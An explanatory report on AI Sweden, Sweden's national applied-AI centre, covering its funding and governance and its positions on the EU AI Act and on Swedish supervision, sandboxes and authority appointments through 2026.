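# AI Sweden's policy work on the EU AI Act and Sweden's AI strategy

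## What AI Sweden is and how it takes part in policy

AI Sweden is Sweden's national centre for applied artificial intelligence. It runs projects in which companies, public bodies and universities develop and test AI together, and it trains their staff. It has its own laboratories in fields such as language models and AI security. It describes its mission as accelerating the use of AI to benefit Swedish society, the country's competitiveness and everyone living there. Since 2021 it has also tried to influence the rules on AI, starting with the EU AI Act (the EU's general law on AI) and then the Swedish government's AI policy.

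The centre is not a public authority or a regulator. It cannot issue binding rules, inspect companies or impose fines, and ministers are free to ignore its advice.

### Origin and legal home

The idea for AI Sweden came largely from Vinnova, the state innovation agency. In a 2018 report, the agency found that AI had great potential in Sweden, but that public research money was poorly coordinated and the leading AI groups were small by international standards. Vinnova concluded that the country needed a national umbrella over regional centres, which it called nodes. Johanna Bergman, who joined the work that year, told Computer Weekly that the founders first consulted industry, authorities, municipalities, regions and universities, and that the new centre clearly ought to work on applied AI rather than fundamental research.

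A much larger programme, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, already supported fundamental research. *A Comparison of AI Policies and Programmes* (Burden, Stenberg and colleagues, 2023) puts that programme's budget at 6.2 billion kronor for 2015 to at least 2031, and Vinnova's support for AI Sweden at about 150 million kronor for 2018 to 2024.

Vinnova approved funding for AI Sweden's first three years in December 2018, when about 20 founding partners had joined, according to AI Sweden's *Vinnova confirms funding for AI Innovation of Sweden* (2018). The centre opened in Gothenburg on 6 February 2019 as AI Innovation of Sweden. By then it had more than 40 partners, according to AI Sweden's *AI Innovation of Sweden officially launched* (2019). It took its present name in September 2020.

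Burden and colleagues explain that AI Sweden is formally a research project coordinated by a company, Lindholmen Science Park AB. The company lists AI Sweden as a programme within its AI unit. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* calls AI Sweden a non-profit organisation. It does work without profit, but that is not its legal form.

Lindholmen Science Park's *Organization* lists the City of Gothenburg as the largest shareholder, with 240 shares. Ericsson, AB Volvo, Volvo Cars, Saab, Telenor Connexion and Scania hold 90 each. AI Sweden, which presents itself as national and neutral, is therefore part of a company owned mostly by the city and six large firms.

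### Money, partners and control

Vinnova remains the main funder. Region Västra Götaland, the regional authority around Gothenburg, also contributes, as do the Swedish Agency for Economic and Regional Growth, the European Regional Development Fund and the partners themselves. AI Sweden's *Impact report 2025* lists a total investment in the centre of 143 million kronor that year, and the centre estimates that the partners' time and equipment were worth over 200 million more.

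Most partners pay an annual fee. Under AI Sweden's *Partnership model*, a company with 500 or more employees pays 500,000 kronor, a small municipality 100,000 and the largest regions a million, while universities contribute work instead of money. Even if all 170 partners paid the large-company rate, the fees would bring in only 85 million kronor, so grants and project money must supply much of the budget.

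AI Sweden's network had over 100 partners in mid-2023. It grew by 30 per cent during 2025, to more than 170, which implies about 130 at the end of 2024. AI Sweden still gave the figure as over 170 in February 2026 and has since updated the figure on its home page to 180. Many of these partners develop or use AI that the AI Act regulates, and some are public authorities.

The partners also govern the centre. Each sends one representative to a yearly Partner Forum, which elects a steering committee of six to ten members. Vinnova, Region Västra Götaland and the host company each appoint one person to serve alongside the elected members. According to AI Sweden's *Governance*, the committee approves the strategic agenda and the budget and appoints the managing director. Linda Palmgren took up that post on 1 October 2026. The chairman of the 2025/26 committee came from the drug company AstraZeneca,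 and the members included the head of the Swedish eHealth Agency and managers from AB Volvo and the defence company Saab.

AI Sweden has criticised the state despite receiving funding from it. In its April 2024 proposal, *An AI Strategy for Sweden*, it pointed out that the government had made no new dedicated investment in AI for six years. AI Sweden depends on grants for AI adoption, so it stands to gain when the government spends more on adoption.

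### The policy team and its priorities

AI Sweden has more than 80 staff, three of whom make up its public policy team. Mikael Ljungblom directs the team, Moa Tivell is senior public policy manager, and Sofia Widegren handles EU policy. The policy function appears to have grown as Ljungblom's role changed from head of communications and public affairs in 2021 to director of public policy and international relations by 2024.

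The team writes position papers and consultation responses and meets politicians. In May 2026, the minister for EU affairs and the minister for social services visited. Before that year's election, AI Sweden invited every party in parliament onto its podcast.

AI Sweden's *Public policy* sets out two priorities for this work:

- **AI sovereignty**, meaning a country's ability to use, develop and control the AI it depends on without undue reliance on foreign suppliers. AI Sweden includes under this heading computing and software that can withstand disruption, a supply of skilled people, faster decisions and international alliances. It does not argue for self-sufficiency. In an opinion piece of May 2026 it wanted Sweden to keep using the leading foreign technology while building enough capacity of its own in critical areas.
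- **Faster adoption in priority sectors**, which it names as healthcare, education, the labour market and defence innovation.

Neither list includes regulation itself. AI Sweden approaches the AI Act as an organisation that wants AI to be used more, and it tends to judge a rule by whether companies and public bodies can apply it in practice.

AI Sweden's papers present its own views rather than the joint opinion of 170 organisations. Four employees signed the consultation response of 18 February 2026, *Remissvar för SOU 2025:101 Anpassningar till AI-förordningen*, and they state that it is based on analysis and priorities within AI Sweden. The leadership wrote the 2024 strategy and took sole responsibility for it. Outside contributors, including Vinnova's director general and Saab's chief strategy officer, commented only as individuals.

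Some partners nevertheless see the centre as a way to influence policy. When Ericsson joined in June 2025, its manager Dag Lindbo said in the announcement by AI Sweden (2025) that one aim was to "influence policy issues at a European level". This is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that Ericsson shaped any particular paper.

### How a Swedish consultation works

Before the Swedish government takes a position on a major proposal, it normally sends the text to agencies, municipalities, companies and associations and asks for written opinions. This procedure is called *remiss*, and each opinion is a *remissvar*, or consultation response.

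For a domestic reform, the government usually starts by appointing an inquiry with written terms of reference. The inquiry publishes its report in the official series SOU, a ministry circulates the report for comment, and the government then decides whether to put a bill to parliament. The inquiry on adapting Swedish law to the AI Act received its terms of reference in 2024 and delivered its report, SOU 2025:101, in October 2025. The government set 23 February 2026 as the deadline for comments, according to its action plan for AI, *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*.

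An EU proposal follows a longer path. The European Commission drafts the law, and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. The Swedish consultation only helps the government form its negotiating position, so an organisation that wants to change the law this way has to persuade the Swedish government, which then has to persuade many other governments.

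AI Sweden was one of 129 bodies that the Swedish Ministry of Infrastructure consulted on the AI Act. The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, and a month later the ministry circulated it under the title *Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler för artificiell intelligens* (2021). Answers were due by 24 June, which gave the bodies just under five weeks. The list also included the armed forces, the tax agency, several courts and hospitals, Amnesty International, Save the Children, the trade union confederations, Volvo and Ericsson.

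Agencies under the government must reply to a consultation request, but they can reply that they have no comments. Everyone else, including AI Sweden, may decline. In the 2026 consultation on SOU 2025:101, for example, the companies registration office, Bolagsverket, replied that it had no views, and the engineering consultancy Sweco declined because it could not spare the resources for a thorough answer.

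The ministry publishes the answers on the government's website. The government does not count them as votes but decides how much weight to give each one, and none of them is binding.

Published documents show what AI Sweden asked for, but its influence is much harder to establish because many others were writing at the same time, including some of its own partners. Luleå Science Park's *AI Sweden (Projektleds av LTU Business)* lists the twelve members of the steering committee that AI Sweden's founding partners elected on 6 May 2021, two weeks before the consultation opened. Six came from organisations that the ministry also invited separately: Ericsson, the AI company Peltarion, the tax agency, the Agency for Digital Government, Karolinska Institutet and Örebro University. If a request from AI Sweden later appears in the Swedish position or the final law, any of these organisations, or none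 of them, may have been the reason.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state. Sweden therefore adds a complementary framework instead of rewriting the Act as Swedish law, as the law firm Setterwalls explains in *A brief update on Sweden's adaptations to the AI Act* (2025). The framework settles, for instance, which authorities supervise the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a further regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to amend and simplify the Act. This outline follows the 2024 text.

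Most of the Act attaches duties to what people use a system for, and not to the technology inside it.

Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. An employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes and under strict conditions.

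The Act permits high-risk systems only under strict requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent check under EU product law. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, policing and border control. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles individuals. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

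**Transparency duties** can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Companies that offer image, sound or text generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it, though the requirement is lighter for art and satire.

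**General-purpose AI** is AI that can serve many tasks and that other companies can build into their products, such as a large language model. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for it; the Council and Parliament added them during the negotiations. Developers of such models must document them, give information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, including evaluating the models' safety and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

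Responsibility also depends on whether an organisation is a *provider* or a *deployer*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional activity. The 2021 proposal called the deployer a "user", and so do papers from that time. If a municipality buys software that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the provider and has more obligations. It must meet the technical requirements and show that the system conforms before selling it. The municipality must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the system's logs and tell applicants that it is using the system.

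A municipality that builds its own ranking tool is also a provider, and a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

AI Sweden's partners fall on both sides of this line. Swedbank, which joined in June 2025, would be the deployer of a high-risk system if it bought an AI tool to assess the creditworthiness of private customers. A municipal partner would also be one if it used AI to decide on welfare benefits. The Act exempts systems for exclusively military purposes, which is relevant to Saab.

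AI Sweden also develops AI models. It built GPT-SW3, the first large Nordic language model, and takes part in OpenEuroLLM, a 34-million-euro project to train open language models for the EU's official languages. The Act's rules on general-purpose AI concern this kind of work, although the Act exempts models that serve only scientific research and reduces some duties for open models.

Its main written interventions, in order of date, are these:

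- **June 2021:** a response to the Ministry of Infrastructure's consultation on the proposed AI Act.
- **September 2022:** a paper on the AI Act while the EU institutions were still negotiating it.
- **April 2024:** *An AI Strategy for Sweden*, AI Sweden's own proposal for a national strategy.
- **June 2025:** a response to the Roadmap for Sweden, the final report of the AI Commission, a committee that the government had appointed in December 2023.
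- **February 2026:** a response to SOU 2025:101, on how Sweden should supervise and support the application of the AI Act.

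## What AI Sweden asked for while the AI Act was negotiated

AI Sweden set out its views on the AI Act in two papers before the EU adopted the law. In June 2021 it opposed the idea of a law specifically for AI. By September 2022 it was mostly asking for amendments.

### The response of June 2021

The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI through an annex that listed techniques, and the Commission could add to the list later. AI Sweden (2021) answered the Swedish government's consultation on 24 June. It asked the EU institutions to:

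- regulate the consequences for individuals and society, whatever technology causes them
- make a new impact assessment with goals for quality of life, welfare services and competitiveness
- refrain from defining AI, because a clear line between AI and other software is nearly impossible to draw.

AI Sweden complained that the annex named very broad fields, which left great uncertainty about what software the law would cover. The term "AI system" had a similar problem, because the draft mostly treated AI systems as single objects with clear boundaries. A bank's fraud check, for instance, may combine hand-written rules, a statistical model and a customer database that several departments share. AI Sweden also found no method in the draft for deciding which uses to add to the high-risk class later.

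The Commission had justified the law in its impact assessment by pointing to certain characteristics of AI systems. AI Sweden replied that these characteristics were not necessarily specific to AI. It predicted that legal uncertainty would drive away investment, research and skilled people, and that the paperwork would be hardest on small firms without lawyers. It gave no figures for these effects.

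### The social-scoring argument

AI Sweden's main example was social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour or personality and treats those with low scores worse. The 2021 draft banned public authorities from doing this with AI. AI Sweden pointed out that an authority could do the same without AI. The ban would not apply, for example, if a clerk used a spreadsheet to refuse people housing support because of unpaid library fines.

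This is still true of the adopted law. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the final ban covers companies as well as authorities, but only when they use an AI system.

Other EU law covers much of the rest, however. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whatever the technology. FPF describes a Dutch tax administration register that recorded signs of possible fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found, without needing the AI Act, that the register was unlawful because it lacked a legal basis and a sufficiently defined purpose. Cases like this weaken AI Sweden's claim that the draft could leave citizens vulnerable, but they support its belief that technology-neutral law can deal with scoring.

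The case for AI-specific rules rests on problems that AI makes worse. A clerk can explain a spreadsheet, but nobody may be able to reconstruct how a trained model reached its result. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, the main employers' organisation and a critic of the draft, accepted in *Swedish Enterprise calls for far-reaching revision of EU AI Act* (2021) that self-learning and opaque systems challenge existing rules, but it wanted to solve the problem within those rules. ITIF, an American think tank, also accepted in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023) that lawmakers should address risks that only AI creates.

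That reasoning justifies requirements for documentation, logs and testing much better than it justifies a ban limited to AI-based scoring. Social scoring is wrong because it treats people unfairly, and it does so equally when done with a spreadsheet. AI Sweden therefore chose the example that best supported its argument, which does not apply as easily to the high-risk rules that make up most of the Act. A gap in the ban also does not show that the ban is useless. Lawmakers could close the gap by widening the ban, but AI Sweden proposed no wording for that.

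### How other Swedish bodies answered

The government's preliminary position already included part of AI Sweden's argument a month before AI Sweden submitted it. In Infrastrukturdepartementet's *Förordning om artificiell intelligens* (2021), dated 26 May, the government supported common EU rules but wanted them to be technology-neutral, proportionate and free of overlap with other law. It also noted that several of the risks could arise from other technology or from human decisions.

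The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which represents 60,000 companies, took the position closest to AI Sweden's. In its *Comments on AI Act proposal* (2021), it asked for technology-neutral rules and wanted the Act to cover only high-risk AI that no other law regulated. It objected in particular to the high-risk label for tools that assess job applications, arguing that such tools are normal in personnel departments and that employers use them partly to avoid human bias.

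RISE, the state-owned research institute, had no objection to the Commission's aim of increasing trust in AI, but its response, *Remissyttrande från RISE avseende kommissionens förslag till förordning om regler för AI-system* (Burden and Stenberg, 2021), raised a question similar to AI Sweden's. Much of what the draft called high-risk is uncontroversial when a person does it, so the law should explain why it becomes risky when an AI does it, perhaps more reliably. Burden and Stenberg had also heard several large software and AI companies welcome regulation because it makes it harder for small competitors to enter the market. This evidence is anecdotal, but it supports AI Sweden's worry about small firms. RISE had gathered some of its views at seminars that AI Sweden helped to arrange, so the two responses were not wholly independent.

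The Swedish Bar Association (Sveriges advokatsamfund, 2021) shared AI Sweden's complaint about vagueness but wanted the opposite remedy. It asked for more precise definitions, including one for "provider", and for a right to ask an authority whether a given system is high-risk. It thought fines of up to 30 million euros or 6 per cent of turnover were hard to defend when the bans were so unclear.

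The consumer association Sveriges Konsumenter (2021) wanted stricter rules. It considered the high-risk class too narrow because the class left out connected toys, smart speakers, the setting of insurance premiums and systems that read people's emotions. It also asked for a consumer right to contest algorithmic decisions. The ministry had not invited the association or the Swedish Consumer Agency to respond, but the association did so anyway.

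Some state agencies were content with the draft. Lantmäteriet, the mapping authority, endorsed most of it in *Yttrande över Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler*, and Jämställdhetsmyndigheten, the gender equality agency, welcomed the risk-based approach.

### The position paper of September 2022

AI Sweden (2022) returned to the subject in an announcement on 16 September 2022, when the Czech government was leading the negotiations in the Council and Sweden was due to take over on 1 January. AI Sweden encouraged partners to cite the paper, borrow from it or pass it on to decision-makers. Anyone who wanted to help influence the negotiations could contact Mikael Ljungblom.

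AI Sweden sounded as alarmed as before, calling for radical changes and warning that the Act could make Europe more dependent on other countries. But it now welcomed the idea of regulating AI according to risk, and most of its demands were changes that negotiators could write into the draft.

The biggest change concerned the definition of AI. In 2021 AI Sweden had told the EU not to define AI at all, but now it asked for the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Its view of definitions had not really changed. It still called any claim to a single future-proof definition hazardous, and it asked readers to read the paper together with the 2021 response. The OECD definition looks like its second choice if the law had to define AI, because people elsewhere recognised it. AI Sweden also suggested a narrow definition, limited to AI that may pose a high risk. This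 was hard to combine with the OECD definition, which is broad and does not depend on risk.

AI Sweden wanted the Act to exclude products already covered by EU safety law. For example, manufacturers may sell industrial machines only if they have removed the risks or reduced them as far as current technology allows. AI Sweden argued that this existing check could also cover the AI component, and that a second check would add cost without improving safety.

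AI Sweden wanted the high-risk class to cover only systems that may seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. The draft classified whole areas of use as high-risk, so it could include harmless tools used in those areas.

AI Sweden also wanted a stronger **European Artificial Intelligence Board**, the body that coordinates the member states. It proposed that technical experts from companies, universities and the public sector sit on the Board beside the states' representatives. The Board would be able to publish opinions on its own initiative, and the Commission would have to consult it before adopting detailed rules under the Act. About two years after the Act entered into force, the Board would write an **interim report** on how the Act had affected innovation, growth, privacy and fundamental rights. In 2021 AI Sweden had wanted a new assessment before the law went any further, but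 it now settled for one after the law was in force.

Finally, AI Sweden asked the EU to **align its rules with those of other democracies**, such as the United States and Canada, and suggested the EU-US Trade and Technology Council as a place to start.

### Who answers for a CV-screening tool

AI Sweden's most far-reaching demand in the paper was to delete the concept of general-purpose AI, which negotiators had added to the draft since AI Sweden's first response. AI Sweden argued that the concept made it unclear who was responsible when several companies contribute to one product.

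Suppose a firm with five employees builds a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It builds the tool on a language model from a much larger company and sells it to a municipality.

Under AI Sweden's proposal, the small firm would be solely responsible for making the tool comply with the Act, and the model company would have no duties in the matter. If the model tended to rank women lower, the firm would have to discover and correct this itself. AI Sweden thought this normal, since every manufacturer has to make sure of the parts it uses. It feared that shared responsibility would mostly burden small companies, which it saw as the usual suppliers of software components, and that many would leave the European market to avoid liability. (The paper refers to liability for damages, but the AI Act works through duties and fines and leaves compensation to other laws.)

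Under the Act as adopted, the firm is still the provider of a high-risk system. The exemption for harmless systems does not apply, because ranking people by their personal characteristics is profiling. The firm cannot pass its obligations on to the model company.

The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires the model company to give firms that build on its model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the model company and the firm using its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs. If the model is free and open-source, the documentation duties in Article 53 do not apply unless it is among the most powerful models, but the companies still need the written agreement.

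The municipality has only a deployer's duties. If it had instead used a general chatbot to rank applicants, it would have become the provider. The chatbot's maker would then have to help the municipality comply, unless the maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

The main objection to AI Sweden's proposal is that the final provider may lack the information it needs. The five-person firm can test its tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, but it cannot see the model's training data or which faults the model company already knows about. An update to the model may also change the results. The firm may not have a contract with the model company. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, writes that firms often reach a model through a cloud service and deal only with the cloud company. He considers help from suppliers vital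 for compliance.

Schnurr also partly supports AI Sweden's position. He warns that suppliers who find their duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to let high-risk systems use their products. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that published his paper, and such companies have an interest in light duties for suppliers. Still, the risk he describes is plausible, especially when a supplier earns little from high-risk uses.

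Burden and Stenberg noticed in 2021 that, without clear rules, contracts between suppliers and customers would favour the stronger party. In the CV case, the stronger party is the model company. AI Sweden assumed that the supplier would be small and the final provider better able to carry the burden. That may be true of many software components, but it is seldom true of large language models. AI Sweden wrote this two months before ChatGPT was released, when fewer firms built products this way. It also had its own interest, because it develops language models.

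In its 2021 response, AI Sweden criticised the Commission for treating AI systems as single objects, when in practice they consist of parts that several organisations share. A year later it wanted one company to be responsible for all the parts, and this position is also in some tension with the earlier criticism.

### The demands and the adopted text

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. They reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The table compares AI Sweden's demands with the law as adopted in 2024.

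| Demand | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate outcomes, not a technology (2021) | The Act applies only to AI, though most duties depend on its use | Rejected |
| Do not define AI (2021) | Article 3 defines an AI system | Rejected |
| New impact assessment (2021) | The negotiations went ahead without one | Rejected |
| OECD definition (2022) | The definition closely follows the OECD's and has no list of techniques | Met |
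| Exclude products already under safety law (2022) | Many such products remain high-risk | Rejected |
| Narrower high-risk class (2022) | Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk | Partly met |
| Delete general-purpose AI (2022) | A whole chapter regulates general-purpose models | Rejected |
| Stronger Board with outside experts (2022) | The Board may give opinions on its own initiative, but only states have seats; outside experts sit on separate advisory bodies | Partly met |
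| Interim report by the Board (2022) | The Commission, not the Board, reviews the Act regularly | Partly met |
| Alignment with other democracies (2022) | The definition is shared, but most of the rules are the EU's own | Partly met |

The new definition did not end the uncertainty that AI Sweden had complained about. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* states that not every automated decision-making system counts as AI, and refers companies to separate guidelines for the details.

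For products, the Act combines the AI check with the existing safety assessment, so a manufacturer does not go through two procedures. The 2021 draft already did this, so AI Sweden gained nothing on this point in 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since, however, made it possible to limit duplicate requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four grounds for exemption from the high-risk class. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. The exemption addresses part of AI Sweden's complaint about harmless tools, but the provider still has to register and to document its reasoning before it sells the system.

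In one respect, the Act moved further from AI Sweden's 2021 position during the negotiations. The first draft mostly regulated uses of AI, whereas the rules on general-purpose AI apply to a type of model and become stricter as more computing is used in training. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that thresholds based on computing could favour particular technologies and may not measure the real risk.

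A match between a request and the final law does not prove that the request influenced it. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise had recommended the OECD's AI principles as a starting point in June 2021, fifteen months before AI Sweden asked for the OECD definition. Sveriges Konsumenter also got part of what it wanted, since emotion recognition and the pricing of life and health insurance are on the final high-risk list. But the ministry had not even invited the association, so it would be rash to give it credit for that. AI Sweden offered to let partners borrow from its paper, so its arguments may have reached negotiators under other names, which makes its influence even harder to trace. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected that the planned rules for general-purpose AI would regulate the technology instead of its use, but even they could not keep the chapter out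 of the Act.

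## Guidance, supervision and testing under the AI Act

After the EU adopted the AI Act, AI Sweden turned to how Swedish organisations would apply it. It produced introductory training in 2025, and in February 2026 it commented on the government's plans for supervision.

### AI Act Ready

On 29 April 2025 AI Sweden released AI Act Ready, a series of six short videos. It made them with Almi, a publicly owned company that advises and lends to small firms. Experts from the consultancy PwC Sweden, the truck maker Scania and the privacy authority IMY (Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten) also took part. According to AI Sweden's *AI Act in focus* (2025), the centre's partners had seen that many Swedish organisations needed help understanding the Act.

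The videos are free and last about 30 minutes in all. AI Sweden's *AI Act Ready* describes them as a basic introduction for Swedish organisations and lists the contents:

1. AI law in general, with speakers from PwC, Almi and AI Sweden
2. an overview of the AI Act, by PwC
3. the roles an organisation can have under the Act, by AI Sweden's lawyer
4. how to classify AI systems by risk, by a legal specialist at IMY
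5. responsibilities and requirements, by a manager at Scania
6. how to apply the Act in practice, by AI Sweden's lawyer.

In half an hour, a personnel manager can learn that a CV-ranking tool is probably high-risk and that the employer and the vendor have different duties. That is not enough to settle a doubtful case, because the answer depends on what the particular system does with people's data. A talk by an IMY lawyer does not bind IMY, which now supervises only part of the Act. The series came out more than a year before the EU postponed the high-risk rules, so viewers need to check elsewhere when those rules apply.

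### What the inquiry proposed

The government's inquiry delivered SOU 2025:101 on 6 October 2025, after just under ten months. Finansdepartementet's *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* (2025) lists the ministries, agencies and association of municipalities and regions that supplied the inquiry's experts. The list includes Vinnova but not AI Sweden or any company.

The inquiry wanted Sweden to add only necessary rules: a new law, a new ordinance and some changes to the secrecy legislation, all taking effect on 2 August 2026. It proposed eleven market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems on the market or in use follow the Act. The telecoms authority PTS (Post- och telestyrelsen) would have the main responsibility and coordinate the others.

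| Field | Proposed authority |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, public benefits, emergency calls | PTS |
| Biometrics, policing, migration and border control, courts and democratic processes | IMY |
| Credit scoring | Finansinspektionen (the financial supervisor) and IMY |
| Pricing of life and health insurance | Finansinspektionen |
| Medical devices | Läkemedelsverket (the medicines agency) |

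Toys, lifts, machines and similar products would go to seven other authorities, such as the work environment agency for machines.

An authority would be able to order an organisation to correct a fault, with or without the threat of a fine. For certain infringements, it could also issue a formal remark or impose a penalty fee. The AI Act lets each country decide whether public bodies can be fined. The inquiry proposed allowing such fines up to a maximum amount, except for the courts' judicial work.

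The Act also requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where organisations develop or test AI systems with guidance from an authority. The inquiry proposed a single sandbox for all sectors. PTS would run it and bring in other authorities for projects that concerned them. PTS, IMY and Finansinspektionen would approve and supervise tests of high-risk systems in real conditions.

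### AI Sweden's response

In its response of 18 February 2026, AI Sweden welcomed the proposals and supported a coordinating authority. It commented only on coordination, sandboxes, testing and support, so it took no position on fines for public bodies, some of which are its partners.

Its main recommendations were these:

- The authorities should agree on how to interpret the Act and issue joint guidance, so that different sectors do not get different answers to the same question.
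- They need clear rules on what secret information they may share and how they protect trade secrets. Otherwise officials may share less than the law allows, and companies may stay away from sandboxes.
- Every authority needs enough technical and practical knowledge of AI, as well as legal knowledge.
- Sandboxes should have a clear division of responsibility and should not expose participants to disproportionate legal or administrative risk.
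- The authorities should turn lessons from sandboxes into general guidance.

AI Sweden also wanted a continuing dialogue between the authorities, companies and the public sector. It warned that without this dialogue, authorities might settle questions about the Act mainly through individual enforcement cases.

Organisations would then get the first clear answer to a question only when an authority opened a case against one of them. That organisation would bear the legal costs and perhaps a penalty, while the others waited. The decision would depend on the facts of one system, and another authority might judge a similar system differently.

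This worry is reasonable, but AI Sweden left out some advantages of enforcement cases. Guidance does not bind the courts, and a text that eleven authorities can agree on may be too general for a doubtful case. An organisation can appeal an enforcement decision, and a court ruling gives others something firmer to rely on. Sweden needs both guidance and enforcement cases, so the question is which comes first. PTS leaned the same way as AI Sweden, writing in *Remissvar Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026) that it was especially important to start quickly on guidance for small and medium-sized companies.

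The Act may also be easier to apply than AI Sweden feared, at least for public agencies. eSam, a cooperation between Swedish agencies, piloted an AI sandbox. Its *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026) describes the Act as manageable, because many of the rules are about keeping order and documenting an agency's AI systems. eSam expected more administration, particularly for high-risk systems, but advised agencies to concentrate on good routines instead of assuming they had to change their technology. A small supplier without an administrative department may find this harder.

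Others shared AI Sweden's concern about coordination. In its *Remiss av SOU 2025:101, betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), the National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) asked for clearer steering of the authorities and an evaluation of the arrangement. The Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions stressed that PTS needed sufficient resources.

The two main business organisations gave more weight to limiting the burden on companies:

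- TechSverige, the trade association for technology companies, wanted Sweden to add nothing beyond what the Act requires. In TechSverige's *A sigh of relief for new AI rules*, it also supported penalties for public bodies, because it took the risk of abuse by the state seriously.
- The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise wanted fast permits for tests in real conditions and, as a rule, a chance for companies to correct faults before an authority intervenes. It accepted fees for the sandbox, since places would be few and valuable. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Remissvar Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026) also contains a warning that shared responsibility between authorities must not make the rules less predictable.

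AI Sweden's recommendations were less specific than many of these. It did not propose who should write the joint guidance or what form it should take, and it suggested no legal wording.

### A test that concerns two authorities

A hypothetical case shows where the recommendations would matter. A municipality wants to use AI to help decide who gets social assistance, the means-tested benefit that Swedish municipalities pay. A supplier has built a system that reads each application and recommends approval, refusal or further investigation. AI systems used for public benefits fall under PTS. The applications contain information about debts, illness and family, so IMY, the data protection authority, is also involved. In this example, the high-risk rules already apply, and the municipality and the supplier want to use PTS's sandbox.

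The supplier first argues that its system is exempt because it only sorts paperwork. That depends partly on whether the system profiles applicants, and the AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR. PTS and IMY therefore both have to interpret that term. Without a common interpretation, the supplier may design the system around PTS's answer and later find that IMY disagrees.

The supplier then shows PTS how the model works and where it fails, and IMY wants to see the same material. PTS warned that it might lack the legal right to share it. Under a provision on secrecy in international cooperation, PTS could share the information only if its own work required it, even if IMY needed it. The inquiry believed that the provision would in principle not apply to the AI Act, but PTS wanted a deeper analysis. PTS has already been unable to forward information to other competent authorities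 for this reason under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

AI Sweden asked for coordinated guidance on secrecy. Guidance helps when officials misunderstand a rule, but it cannot authorise them to do what the law does not permit. PTS more usefully proposed that the government consider whether the secrecy legislation itself is sufficient.

During the test, the system recommends refusal more often for applicants born abroad. Someone at PTS has to judge whether the training data caused this or whether the applications really differed, and how many cases the test needs to tell whether the difference is due to chance. A lawyer without technical competence could not do this. The inquiry had proposed a two-year time limit for some penalty fees. PTS said in its response that it feared authorities might not discover an infringement in time, partly because high-risk systems are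 hard to test.

A caseworker might later follow a mistaken recommendation, and a family might lose money it was entitled to. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, providers in a sandbox remain liable for damage to others. They are not fined under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, and they are not fined under data protection law if IMY took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. The article gives this protection to providers and does not mention deployers, such as the municipality. The municipality's lawyers might therefore advise it to stay out of the sandbox, which is what AI Sweden feared when it asked for clear responsibility.

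When the test ends, the supplier receives a report from PTS. Many of Sweden's 290 municipalities would want to read it, but the Act allows PTS to publish it only if the supplier agrees. General guidance based on the test could pass on the lessons without revealing the supplier's secrets.

### The authorities appointed in June 2026

Regeringen's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026) appointed five authorities on 4 June 2026. PTS, IMY, Finansinspektionen and Läkemedelsverket became market surveillance authorities in the fields the inquiry had proposed for them, listed in the table above. Läkemedelsverket and the accreditation agency Swedac approve the independent bodies that check high-risk products. PTS also became Sweden's contact point under the Act and must set up the sandbox.

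The government left out the seven other product authorities. It did not name PTS to coordinate the rest, nor did it instruct the authorities to develop a common interpretation. The assignment runs only until 31 December 2026. The inquiry had seen reasons for a temporary appointment while the government continued to prepare the new law.

None of AI Sweden's recommendations appears in the decision. PTS and IMY could nevertheless agree on joint guidance without waiting for a new law.

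### The Digital Omnibus on AI

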